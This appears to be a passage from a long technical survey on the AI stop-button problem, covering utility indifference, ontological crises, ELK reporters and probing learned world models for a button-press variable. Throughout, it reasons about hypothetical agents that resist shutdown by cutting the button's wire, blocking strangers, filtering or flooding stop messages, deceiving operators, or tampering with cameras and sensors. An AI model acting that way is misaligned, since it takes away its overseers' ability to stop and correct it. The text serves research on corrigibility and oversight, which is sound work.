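The narrow definition creates new motives for the agent too. If the button also cuts the agent's power, a stranger's press stops the agent without compensation. The agent would therefore use resources to keep strangers away from the button, just as it resisted the remote power cut that the designers had left out. Locking the door, for example, would also keep out a visitor who wanted to press the button because they had noticed a fire.

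The definitions have the opposite effect on the agent's motives when the agent persuades the operator. If any signal counts, Soares and colleagues' agent can gain by persuading an operator to press the button after a disappointing result, as it gained from the mechanical arm. If only free decisions count, the agent gets no compensation for a press obtained by deception, so it has no such reason to deceive the operator.

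No column covers an operator whom the agent has talked out of pressing the button, as in Carey and Everitt's counterexample, because she neither presses it nor decides to stop the agent. Vigilance covers this case because it concerns what she ought to have asked for. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that imposes vigilance as a constraint on the agent's actions, but checking the constraint requires the human's true utility function. As they point out, designers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for the human's instructions.

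## When the agent replaces its model of the world

Each definition of the shutdown event so far refers to something in the agent's model, such as an observation, a signal or an operator's decision. An agent that learns may later adopt a better model that lacks it. The laboratory agent, for example, might replace its yes-or-no variable "pressed" with voltages, memory buffers and people, while its utility function still refers to "pressed".

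The result depends on how the agent's software handles the missing variable. If the software treats it as "no", the agent keeps working when the operators push the button. It also expects no compensation for any shutdown, so it has a reason to resist, like the agent that faced an unlisted power cut. If the software assigns zero probability to a press, the compensation term is again undefined. The "no" default is harder to notice, because the agent may seem normal until somebody pushes the button.

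De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms. The agent can't plan until it works out what its goal means in the new model.

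An agent avoids the crisis if its utility function refers only to its raw inputs, because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory in general, since designers care about the world and an input is only a proxy for it. The objection is weaker for a stop button. Holtman deliberately tied his agent's indifference to the signal on an input line, and that rule can survive any change in the rest of the model, but not a change in the inputs themselves, such as a move to a computer where the button's wire ends at a different port.

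### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes a method for translating the old goal. He works with two small models, the old O₀ and the new O₁. Each has a finite set of states that the agent never observes directly. At every step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of each next state from each current state. Another table, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state. Both models use the same actions and readings.

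The old utility function, U, is defined only on the states of O₀. De Blanc therefore looks for a map, φ, that translates each state of O₁ into a state of O₀, or into several with a probability for each. The agent values a new state by translating it with φ and averaging U over the result. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close.

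To find φ, he adds a second map in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With good maps, each model can simulate the other. Translating a state of O₁ into O₀, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give about the same answer as O₁ gives directly. The predicted sensor readings should agree too. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 when an approximation is exact and infinite when it rules out something that can happen. He chooses the two maps that minimise the total:

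Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums run over all actions x. The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the table sizes incompatible, so this version follows the paper's prose.

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The obvious goal is still to stand at the right end, though de Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the agent might stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than expected.

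A simple search program found several solutions in ten runs from random starting points. In the best one, φ maps the two new end cells to the two old end cells, and the second and fourth new cells to the second and third old cells. It maps the middle new cell to the second old cell with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and every other new cell gets 0.

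This works well because a sensor reading identifies the right end. If the goal were the third of the four cells, the same φ would give the middle cell a utility of 0.496 and the fourth cell 1, so the agent would move to the fourth. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is true at the ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

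De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models. Another concern is that the method has several solutions, so the agent's goal can depend on which φ the search finds.

### One press, three variables

De Blanc's method can be applied to the shutdown button, although he doesn't discuss shutdown. The old model has one yes-or-no variable, "pressed". The new model replaces it with three: whether the operator intends to stop the agent, whether the button's contact is closed, and whether a stop message is waiting in the agent's queue.

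Until now, the three have always agreed. On every night with a press, the operator wanted a shutdown, the contact closed and the message arrived. On every other night, none of these happened. Two translations therefore fit the whole record:

- *Message translation.* "Pressed" means that a stop message is in the queue.
- *Intention translation.* "Pressed" means that the operator intends to stop the agent.

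Suppose an operator deliberately pushes the button and the contact closes, but the queue is full and drops the message. The agent sees the operator through a camera and is 95% sure she wants it to stop.

| Case | Message translation | Intention translation |
|---|---|---|
| Past nights with a press | Stops | Stops |
| Past nights without a press | Carries on | Carries on |
| Deliberate push, message lost | Carries on | Stops |
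| Nobody pushes, software fault creates a message | Stops | Carries on |

Under the intention translation, the agent stops after the lost message because 95% is above the threshold of about 91% from the laboratory example. If the camera were broken, the agent would probably carry on under both translations.

The translations also give the agent different motives beforehand. With the message translation, it has no reason to protect the message, so it would fill the queue with its own data for even a small gain. With the intention translation, it gets no compensation if a false message cuts its power, just as it got none for a stranger's press. It therefore has a reason to install a filter that blocks messages it judges false, and the filter may block a real command.

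Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, and the record covers only two. Each of the other six could count as a press or not, so 2⁶ = 64 translations fit every past night. Further nights of the same kind wouldn't rule out any of the 64. The operators could stage the missing combinations and label them, but with ten such variables and only two combinations on record, they would have 1,022 to stage.

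De Blanc's criterion would choose among the 64 by comparing predicted sensor readings. Suppose that the agent's only relevant reading is the content of its queue. After a lost message, the new model predicts an empty queue. If φ translated that state as "pressed" with certainty, the old model would predict a stop message and give an empty queue zero probability, so the divergence would be infinite. If φ gave "pressed" a probability of 50%, the divergence would be 1 bit, and at 0% it would be 0. The terms for what happens next could favour a higher probability of "pressed", since an ignored operator may push again, but they could never raise it to 100%. The method therefore favours the message translation because the message is the part of the chain that the agent senses, whether or not it is what the operators meant by a press.

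*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* leaves all of this open. Its design has two subagents bet their influence over the agent on the state of the button. The proposal lists three unsolved problems: how to make the subagents agree on what counts as a press, how to make their definition match the operator's, and how to keep both the agreement and the match stable as the subagents learn. Suppose the subagent with the normal goal defines a press by the message, and the shutdown subagent defines it by the contact. If the contact closes but the message is lost, each subagent concludes that it has won its bet, and both claim control.

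### An agent with a favourite translation

An agent that could choose its own translation might choose the one with the highest expected utility, just as the agent in the coin example gained by editing the rule that sorted its observations. Suppose that on 10% of nights the queue overflows, which creates a false stop message and also ruins the analysis. With the message translation, those nights count as presses, and the agent expects 100 under Soares and colleagues' formula. If "pressed" means a closed contact, it expects 0.9 × 100 = 90.

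In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski contrasts agents that try to predict the reward they will receive with what he calls observation-utility agents. An agent that predicts its reward has a reason to hack whatever system supplies it. An observation-utility agent has no such reason because, like the agent with a fixed list of presses, it scores its plans with its current utility function.

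For the laboratory agent, this removes the motive to pick the translation worth 100, but it doesn't determine which translation to pick. The current utility function refers to the old variable, which doesn't settle whether an overflow counts as "pressed".

A complete answer might look like the analysis that Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* calls for, which would show that an agent treats the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact, not as something its own decisions can affect. De Blanc's criterion partly does this, because φ depends only on the structure of the models and not on what the agent would gain. But the agent could still influence φ by choosing its experiments, since these affect which model it ends up with. Calculating the compensation separately for each observation also helps, because both translations are then worth 90.

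### Unknown substance and unknown representation

Arbital's main example is an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks precise, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But programmers could still fail to specify it for either of two reasons:

- *Unknown substrate.* They may not know what the world is ultimately made of. A carbon atom has six protons and protons are made of quarks, but there may be something beneath quarks.
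- *Unknown representation.* They may know exactly what diamond is but not how to find it in the agent's model, which could be a program in a format that nobody can read.

Arbital illustrates the effect of an unknown substrate with hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. Because the agent in effect cares only about diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms, it then tries to make diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer.

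A shutdown rule could fail in the same way. If the designers restrict the agent to models that contain "pressed", the agent may explain a lost message with a contrived model in which nobody pressed anything and the camera showed a false image. The agent would then be indifferent to a variable that exists only in that model.

New physics otherwise poses little threat to the specification of a shutdown button, since a discovery below the level of quarks would not change which voltage means "closed". Not knowing how the agent represents a button press is a bigger problem. According to Arbital, this problem is likely to arise much earlier, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent something it already knows about. The laboratory agent might merge "pressed", "power failure" and "end of shift" into a single variable for nights that end early, because its scheduling requires no finer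 distinction.

Arbital calls the task of reattaching a goal to a changed model utility rebinding, and reports that there is no known candidate formula that would produce commonsense results. De Blanc's method could count as one for small finite models. Rebinding also raises questions that didn't arise under the original model. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to people deciding how much chimpanzees matter once they see persons as combinations of mental abilities. Armstrong's lemma about refining classes of worlds doesn't help here because it covers divisions of the old classes, not new categories that cut across them.

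For the button, the equivalent of carbon-14 might be a stop message that a maintenance script sends every month. The operators can decide whether it counts as a press, but physics and the press record don't settle the question. Arbital suggests rebinding the clear cases first, then identifying the doubtful ones and asking the programmers about them. A shutdown rule can also simply count every doubtful case as a press.

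### A press and a human value

John Wentworth posed a more general version of the question in 2020, called the pointers problem. People mostly care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes, so human values depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world. An AI meant to serve those values has to work out what the variables correspond to in the world or in its own model. Some correspond to nothing, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts.

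People also want the things themselves, not just the belief that they have them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows somebody pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. If one world contains a massacre that the pictures don't show, the person may rank that world highly, and the AI learns that massacres are acceptable as long as they stay out of sight.

A button press should be easier to translate into the agent's new model than a value such as the happiness of strangers. The designers built the button, so they know it exists and what it is connected to. They can also push it and check whether the press shows up in the agent's model, a test they can't run on the happiness of people they will never meet.

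A theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, makes part of this comparison precise. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latent variables. One agent's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions. Redundancy requires that either observation alone is enough to work out the variable. Mediation requires that, once the variable is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. For example, the temperature of a gas can be estimated from either of two separate portions of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no information about the other.

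Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a variable is a natural latent, the other agent's variables determine it, provided those variables fully explain the link between the two observations. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee.

For the button, the two observations could be a log of the contact's voltage and a log of the messages. A physical press can be read from either log, and given the press, the remaining noise in the two logs is unrelated. The press is then approximately a natural latent, and a new model that predicts and explains both logs must contain enough information to recover it. The operator's intention doesn't qualify, because an accidental push leaves the same records in both logs as a deliberate one. The intention is much closer to Wentworth's human values than the press is.

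The guarantee requires both models to make the same predictions, but the agent replaced the old model because the new one predicts better. If the old model always expected a closed contact to produce a message, the two models disagree about lost messages, which are the cases in dispute.

The approximate version of the theorem also measures error as an average, in bits of remaining uncertainty. If the two logs disagree on one night in a thousand, the message log leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the contact. That is a fifth of the corresponding error in Wentworth and Lorell's own worked example, which compares the majority results of two batches of 1,000 coin flips. The translation would score very well on this measure, even though the one bad night could be the night when the operators needed the button. De Blanc's criterion avoids this particular weakness because it adds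 up the mismatches state by state, giving a rare state as much weight as a common one.

### Knowing what the operators mean

Some researchers think that a capable agent will solve the translation problem by itself. In the discussion of Wentworth's argument, one participant expected a very capable AI to understand what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to mean. People could then find the AI's variable for a concept just by describing the concept in English.

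Some evidence supports this view. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have picked out most of the things that words could refer to. Researchers have also found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to converge on similar ones.

A commenter on Arbital's account applies the same reasoning to changes of model. Arbital warns that an agent told to ask its programmers about doubtful cases might lose track of who they are, because its definition of a programmer could break too. The commenter replies that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is can teach it again under the new physics, though its beliefs about the word will more likely adjust automatically. On this view, the difficulty arises only because the diamond example leads people to write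 a definition by hand.

Wentworth answered that knowing what people mean doesn't make an agent act on it. He imagined an AI that wants a person to push an approval button as often as possible. The person promises to push it if the AI designs a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still deliver a design with harmful side effects, as long as the person won't notice them until after pushing the button.

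The same problem arises with shutdown in the lost message example. The agent with the message translation is 95% sure that the operator wants it to stop, and it could tell her so. It carries on because its utility function refers to the queue, not to her intention. Better understanding would raise its confidence to 99%, but it would still carry on.

The participant who expected the AI to understand people suggested splitting the question into a pointers problem (finding the right variable) and a motivation problem (making the agent care about it). Wentworth agreed that some parts of alignment lie outside the pointers problem. But he maintained that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, people must be able to identify it before they can build an objective around it.

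Wentworth's argument is the stronger one when applied to utility indifference. The method attaches a compensation term to a particular variable, so someone has to specify that variable at the start and again after each change of model. The opposing view is more plausible for agents whose designers don't write a utility function. Language models already carry out ordinary requests, even though nobody has located the variables that represent those requests. But a designer also has no obvious place to attach the compensation term in a language model.

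Demski describes a possible middle course in *The Pointers Problem*. An agent with what he calls a compressed pointer can aim to cooperate with people's goals without a full description of them. A shutdown rule based on such a pointer would be "stop when the operators want you to", and the agent would fill in the details from what it learns. The rule could survive many changes of model because it doesn't mention contacts or queues. But the agent would still need to pick out the operators and what they want in each new model, so the rule is a version of the intention translation and gives the agent the same motive to filter out messages that the operators didn't intend.

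Designers may avoid much of the problem by limiting how the model changes, as Holtman recommended when he advised against agents that rebuild their own reasoning. Arbital also describes the problem as one of those more likely to be avoided in practice, if programmers can read updates to the agent's model as fast as they arrive, or if routine updates leave certain levels of the model intact. A button is a good candidate for such a level, because designers could require every new model to keep separate variables for the contact and the message, and test both after each update.

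## Finding the button press inside a learned model

Programmers who write a world model by hand can give the button's contact its own variable. Training instead adjusts a large set of unlabelled numbers until the model predicts its data well. The designers then have to work out which of those numbers, if any, represent a button press, because the compensation term depends on the answer.

### Learners with no world model

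Some learning agents have no world model to search. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The simplest such agents keep a table that estimates, for every state s and action a, the total reward Q(s, a) that will follow from taking a in s. The table doesn't predict what happens next, so it has no entry for a button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked whether such agents would still learn to avoid interruptions.

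"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip is now worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the unrewarded walk out, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. The interventions have unintentionally changed its task.

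Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat the interruption as a change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When somebody presses the button, software makes the agent follow a substitute policy, such as standing still. The agent's record then looks as if the agent chose to do this.

Whether the remedy works depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules are:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

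Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent actually takes there. The maximum is over all actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

On a single trip, ignoring γ and everything that happens afterwards, the robot walks out and the software forces it to stop half the time. Q-learning values the walk by the best action available outside, which is carrying a box, so the walk is worth 1. The forced stops lower only the estimate for stopping. Sarsa averages over the actions that followed, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. That is less than the 0.6 for staying inside, so the Sarsa robot stays inside while the Q-learning robot goes out. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing a′ in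 the update rule with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whatever the software forced the agent to do.

Their proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Constant interruption would stop the agent from trying every action, so the software must sometimes ignore an interruption. Under one schedule they allow, an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the software still ignores about 7% of button presses after a million steps, and a smaller c lowers that share.

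The forced action is a kind of modelled event for the robot. Suppose instead that a person picks up the robot while it is carrying a box, without involving the software. The record then shows "carry" followed by no reward half the time, so Q-learning's estimate for carrying drops to 0.5 and the robot stays inside. The robot can learn to avoid any intervention that is recorded as an outcome instead of an action.

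Arbital's entry on utility indifference attributes Orseau and Armstrong's result to "a particular kind of blindness" in learners such as Q-learning. Q-learning always values a state by the best action available there, so its table can't represent a future in which something stops it from taking that action. The entry considers this limitation unlikely in a general AI. It also points out that Orseau and Armstrong leave out agents that can rewrite their own code, so they don't address whether an agent would keep its shutdown function.

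Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of their result for a much more capable, idealised agent. It considers every computable deterministic environment, plans with the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores. Its world model covers only how the environment responds to actions, and its plans assume that it will carry out the actions it has chosen, so the criticism applies to it too.

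The criticism seems right for agents that plan with a model of themselves in the world. If the log contains nights that ended early, a model that predicts the log well will predict more of them. Orseau and Armstrong's list of open problems includes a case where the agent needs such predictions. If operators interrupt an agent every night at 2 a.m., it should leave its work in good order beforehand, which it can't do without representing the interruption. They suggest this case may need a completely different solution. They also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating values, can easily be made interruptible.

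### The lamp and the contact

Suppose the laboratory agent plans with a learned model, and its record includes 1,000 nights with a press. On each of those nights, the button's contact closed and a lamp on the control panel lit, and neither happened on any other night. The designers find a variable in the model that is high on exactly those 1,000 nights, label it "press" and attach the compensation term to it.

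The variable could track the contact, the lamp or some mixture of the two. All of these fit the record perfectly, so studying the record more closely can't show which one it tracks.

Later the lamp wears out and fails to light in 1 press out of 20. An event tied to the contact still covers every press, but an event tied to the lamp misses about 50 of the next 1,000. If the lamp had been failing at that rate all along, the chance of the earlier record of 1,000 presses without a failure would have been 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³. That record is excellent evidence that the lamp worked during those presses, but it doesn't show that the lamp would keep working.

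The missed presses also change what the agent does beforehand. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a press each night and the button cuts the agent's power. The chance of a press with a dark lamp is then 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. Under Soares and colleagues' formula, an agent whose event is the lamp counts only the nights when the lamp stays dark, or 71.5% of the total. On those nights, the chance of losing power is 1.5 / 71.5, or about 2.1%. In the table, a finished analysis is worth 100, a new bulb subtracts 1, and cutting the wire between the button and the power supply subtracts 0.5.

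| Agent's action | Expected utility if the event is the lamp | Expected utility if the event is the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 97.9 | 100 |
| Replace the bulb | 99 | 99 |
| Cut the wire | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The agent whose shutdown event is the lamp lighting would be willing to repair the lamp, as the operators would want. But it cuts the wire instead, because that is easier and works just as well for the agent. It can also cause false presses more easily than the agent that built a mechanical arm, since it only has to light the lamp after a disappointing result.

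Two deliberate tests can show what the variable tracks much sooner than waiting for the lamp to fail. Operators who test the button once a month would need 14 months for an even chance of seeing one press that leaves the lamp dark, and almost five years for a 95% chance. Instead, they can unscrew the bulb and press the button, then light the lamp by hand with nobody near the button, and check each time whether the variable goes high. These tests are milder than the ones Holtman and Turner argued about, because they change the lamp and not the agent's opportunities.

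The tests may still find no separate contact variable to switch to. The contact and the lamp always agreed in training, so a single number was enough to predict both. If the model learned only that number, its response to a press that doesn't light the lamp is an arbitrary result of training.

### Asking the model instead of searching it

Another approach is to train part of the system to answer questions about what the model has worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the main difficulty with this. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes in video from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video looks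 best.

Some plans produce a good video by tampering with the camera or putting a fake diamond in the vault. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must reflect the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and must hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

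At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the direct translator looks up the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

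The two reporters give identical answers on every training example, so training does not directly favor the translator. If people mislabel some examples, the simulator does better because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues focus especially on the case where the predictor and people represent the world in different terms, which is the ontology identification problem that de Blanc's agent faced.

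Suppose the laboratory's designers train a reporter to answer "Has an operator pressed the button?" Staff who watch the control panel through a camera provide the labels.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Press, lamp lights | Yes | Yes |
| No press, lamp dark | No | No |
| Press, lamp fails | Yes | No |
| No press, faulty lamp lights | No | Yes |

The first two rows contain all of the training data. If the compensation term depends on the reporter's answer and the reporter is a human simulator, the event is once again the lamp, or more precisely anything that would make the staff believe the button had been pressed, including a doctored camera image.

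Labels for a button press can be better than labels for a hidden diamond, because the operator knows when she has pressed the button. The designers could get their labels from her and include some presses with the bulb removed. A reporter that simulates the operator would then answer "yes" in the third row too.

The translator and the simulator would still give different answers if the agent replaced the real button with an unconnected copy. When the operator pushes the copy, she believes that she has pressed the button, so the simulator answers "yes". The translator answers "no" because nobody touched the real one. The simulator's answer is more useful here because the operator wants the agent to stop. A designer who chooses the translator therefore still has to decide what the question means.

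The designers could also add sensors, such as a second lamp and a microphone to pick up the click. Christiano and colleagues consider independent sensors a good precaution but are not satisfied with relying on them. They think that sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat all the sensors at once, and that it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond in their example from the AI that guards it.

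Later work at the center tried other ways to favour the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal based on the difference in the table. When two situations produce the same picture, the simulator must give the same answer to both, while the translator can tell them apart. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* informally describes a follow-up approach that aims to separate cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in place from cases where it predicts that somebody will tamper with the cameras. For the button, the same distinction would separate a lamp that lights because of a press from one that lights for any other reason.

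These arguments are thought experiments. They show that training on easy cases doesn't guarantee a translator, but not which kind of reporter training would produce in practice. They also assume that the predictor has worked out what happened. This is plausible for a diamond thief, whose actions affect later frames. But a model that has seen only 1,000 perfect presses may not represent the contact separately from the lamp, in which case a reporter would have no information about the contact to report.

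### Reading variables with probes

Researchers usually measure how much a learned world model's internal state reveals about named features of the world by training a probe, a small model that predicts one labelled quantity from that state. The world model stays fixed while the probe learns.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) probes LeWM, a model that learns from camera images by predicting a compressed internal description, or latent state, of the next image instead of its pixels. Both linear probes and small neural networks could recover physical quantities from the latent state. When the model ran forward on its own predictions, it preserved the overall layout of the scene but did not fully preserve finer details, such as the angle of a robot's end-effector. A lamp on a control panel is also a fine detail, so a model could predict the laboratory's layout correctly and the lamp poorly.

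In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested LeWM and two other models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on three simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They collected 1,000 sequences of random actions for each task, trained their probes on 80% of them and tested on the rest. They reported each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control with shuffled labels, so 0% is perfect and 100% is no better than the control. Errors were 0–7% for positions in most conditions, and 3–22% for velocities.

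On these figures, the models appear to contain the right variables, but their predictions can be inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also ran each model forward on its own predictions and compared the result with the latent state that the model inferred from the real images. After ten steps on the cart and pole, TD-MPC2 scored 97% on this measure when given the exact physical state, but only 30% when given images. Both TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could still solve tasks with very inaccurate predictions. In a separate demonstration with the true simulator, the researchers added noise to the predicted transitions but kept the description of the current state exact. The probes continued to score perfectly as the predictions got worse.

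This matters for utility indifference because the compensation term concerns presses that haven't happened yet. For each plan it considers, the agent has to recognise a press in a predicted state several steps ahead. A probe that detects every press in the current state could still fail on predicted states. The experiment only suggests such a failure, since all its variables were continuous, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider leave open whether their results extend to discrete ones.

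The velocity result suggests a second problem. A single image doesn't show how fast something is moving, and when TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one image instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than with shuffled labels. A press that lasts a fraction of a second may similarly fall between two images, and the model would then have to infer it from something that lasts longer, such as the lamp.

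Whether the button has been pressed is a yes-or-no fact, and *EVOKE* (2026) describes probes for facts of that kind in a language model that plays games. The probes predict whether an object will be hot, cool, clean, held or contained in something after an action. The researchers ran the actions in a simulator to get the labels. They used 120 games to train the probes, 36 to choose their settings, and 134 unseen games to test them. Probes that read the state before the action scored from 60 out of 100 for "contained" to 87 for "hot".

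Scores like these would be too low for a stop button. Suppose a probe correctly classified 87% of the nights with a press and the same share of the nights without one. In 1,000 nights with 300 presses, it would miss 39 presses and report 91 false ones.

The most useful part of the experiment for finding the button press is a control that uses only actions whose wording appears in the same game with different outcomes, so a probe can't succeed by reading the wording alone. The equivalent for the laboratory would be pairs of nights on which the lamp looks the same but the contact is in a different state.

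Designers can also make a variable easier to find by training the model to represent it. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) adds the probe's error to the world model's training objective. This made world features easier to decode from the network's hidden state. The network's predictions also drifted less when it ran without feedback, under both the training policy and a random policy, but only at some points in the game.

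For the button, this would mean labelling the contact's state during training and penalising the model whenever a probe can't recover it. The method resembles Holtman's separate variable for the input signal, but it can't distinguish the contact from the lamp if every label fits both.

### When a cue stands in for the cause

World models often perform worse when conditions change. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing them, includes experiments that alter details such as the background and the colour, shape and size of objects. Even mild changes sharply reduced planning success for most models. In one experiment, LeWM planned how to push a block, and its prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so an operator couldn't have used the size of the error to tell which plans would fail. These experiments measured task success, not whether named variables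 could be decoded, so they only suggest that a variable for the button press would be fragile too.

An experiment in *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) is much closer to the lamp. A model learned to predict how an agent pushes a block from noisy measurements of the physical state and some irrelevant variables, which had a correlation of 0.95 with how the agent and the block touched. When Resani and Shi reversed the correlation at test time, the model's prediction error rose to 2.9 times its previous level, because it had been relying partly on the irrelevant variables.

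To fix this, they showed the model pairs of examples with the same physical state and action but different irrelevant variables, and penalised any difference between its predictions for the two. On two test runs, this reduced the error under the reversed correlation by 44% and 55%, and raised the error under ordinary conditions by about 4%. For the operators, such a pair would be two recordings of the same press, one with a working bulb and one without.

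The remedy worked less well when the model learned its own variables from images. The penalty reduced the influence of the irrelevant variables on the model's internal state, but it also made the predictions less accurate. Resani and Shi attribute this to the penalty treating all directions in the internal state alike, when a few of them carry almost all the physical information. The result with given variables applies fairly directly to the lamp example, but the result with learned variables suggests that the remedy may work less well in models like the laboratory agent's.

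*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) describes a test based on the same idea. One of its environments, a room with two doors, changes how a cue relates to what happens next. The change is meant to show whether a model has learned the mechanism or only the cue.

Resani and Shi also find where an action first takes effect by saving the complete state of a simulator and running it forward twice, once with the action and once without. Whatever differs first is what the action changed directly. In a small artificial system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, a model that only had to pick a single target for each action picked an irrelevant variable in every test case. With labels from the paired runs and a small change to another setting, it picked the right target 99.95% of the time. In a simulation of the laboratory, running the same procedure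 with and without a press should show the contact changing before the lamp.

The simulation has to record observations often enough to separate successive events. In one system, effects passed from object to object in four stages. As more of these stages fell within a single observation, the model's score for identifying direct links dropped from 0.999 to 0.337, while its overall prediction error hardly changed. When observations are too infrequent, a chain in which A affects B and B affects C produces the same data as a fork in which A affects both.

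For the button, the chain would run from the contact to the lamp and then to the stop message, while the fork would run from the contact to both. A dead bulb blocks the message in the chain but not in the fork. An agent that observes the panel once a second can't learn which wiring it has unless it sees a press that doesn't light the lamp. The method also needs a simulator that can restore its exact state, which a real laboratory doesn't offer.

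### When data can identify a variable

Mathematical results on identifiability show when learning is guaranteed to recover the variables behind the data. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove one for LeJEPA, a training method related to LeWM's. They write z for the true latent variables, g for the unknown process that turns them into observations, and h(z) for the latent state that the trained model ends up with. Training looks at pairs of observations, such as successive video frames, whose latent variables are z and z′. The theorem assumes the following:

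- The latent variables are independent of one another.
- Each follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which stays the same over time.
- From one observation to the next, z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1.

The model is trained to make h(z) and h(z′) as similar as possible, while h(z) as a whole must follow a Gaussian distribution. With N latent variables, the average squared difference between h(z) and h(z′) is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

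The proof relies on linear features persisting better over time than nonlinear ones. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function of a latent variable has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive observations, while a purely quadratic feature has only 0.81. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes h(z) and h(z′) less similar, and training eliminates it. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, stable distributions and additive noise, only those with Gaussian variables have this guarantee.

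A button press meets almost none of these conditions. It is a yes-or-no variable, the contact and the lamp are almost perfectly correlated instead of independent, and the lamp's behaviour changes as it wears out. The theorem therefore does not cover the press, and is relevant only as an example of how strong the assumptions behind a guarantee can be.

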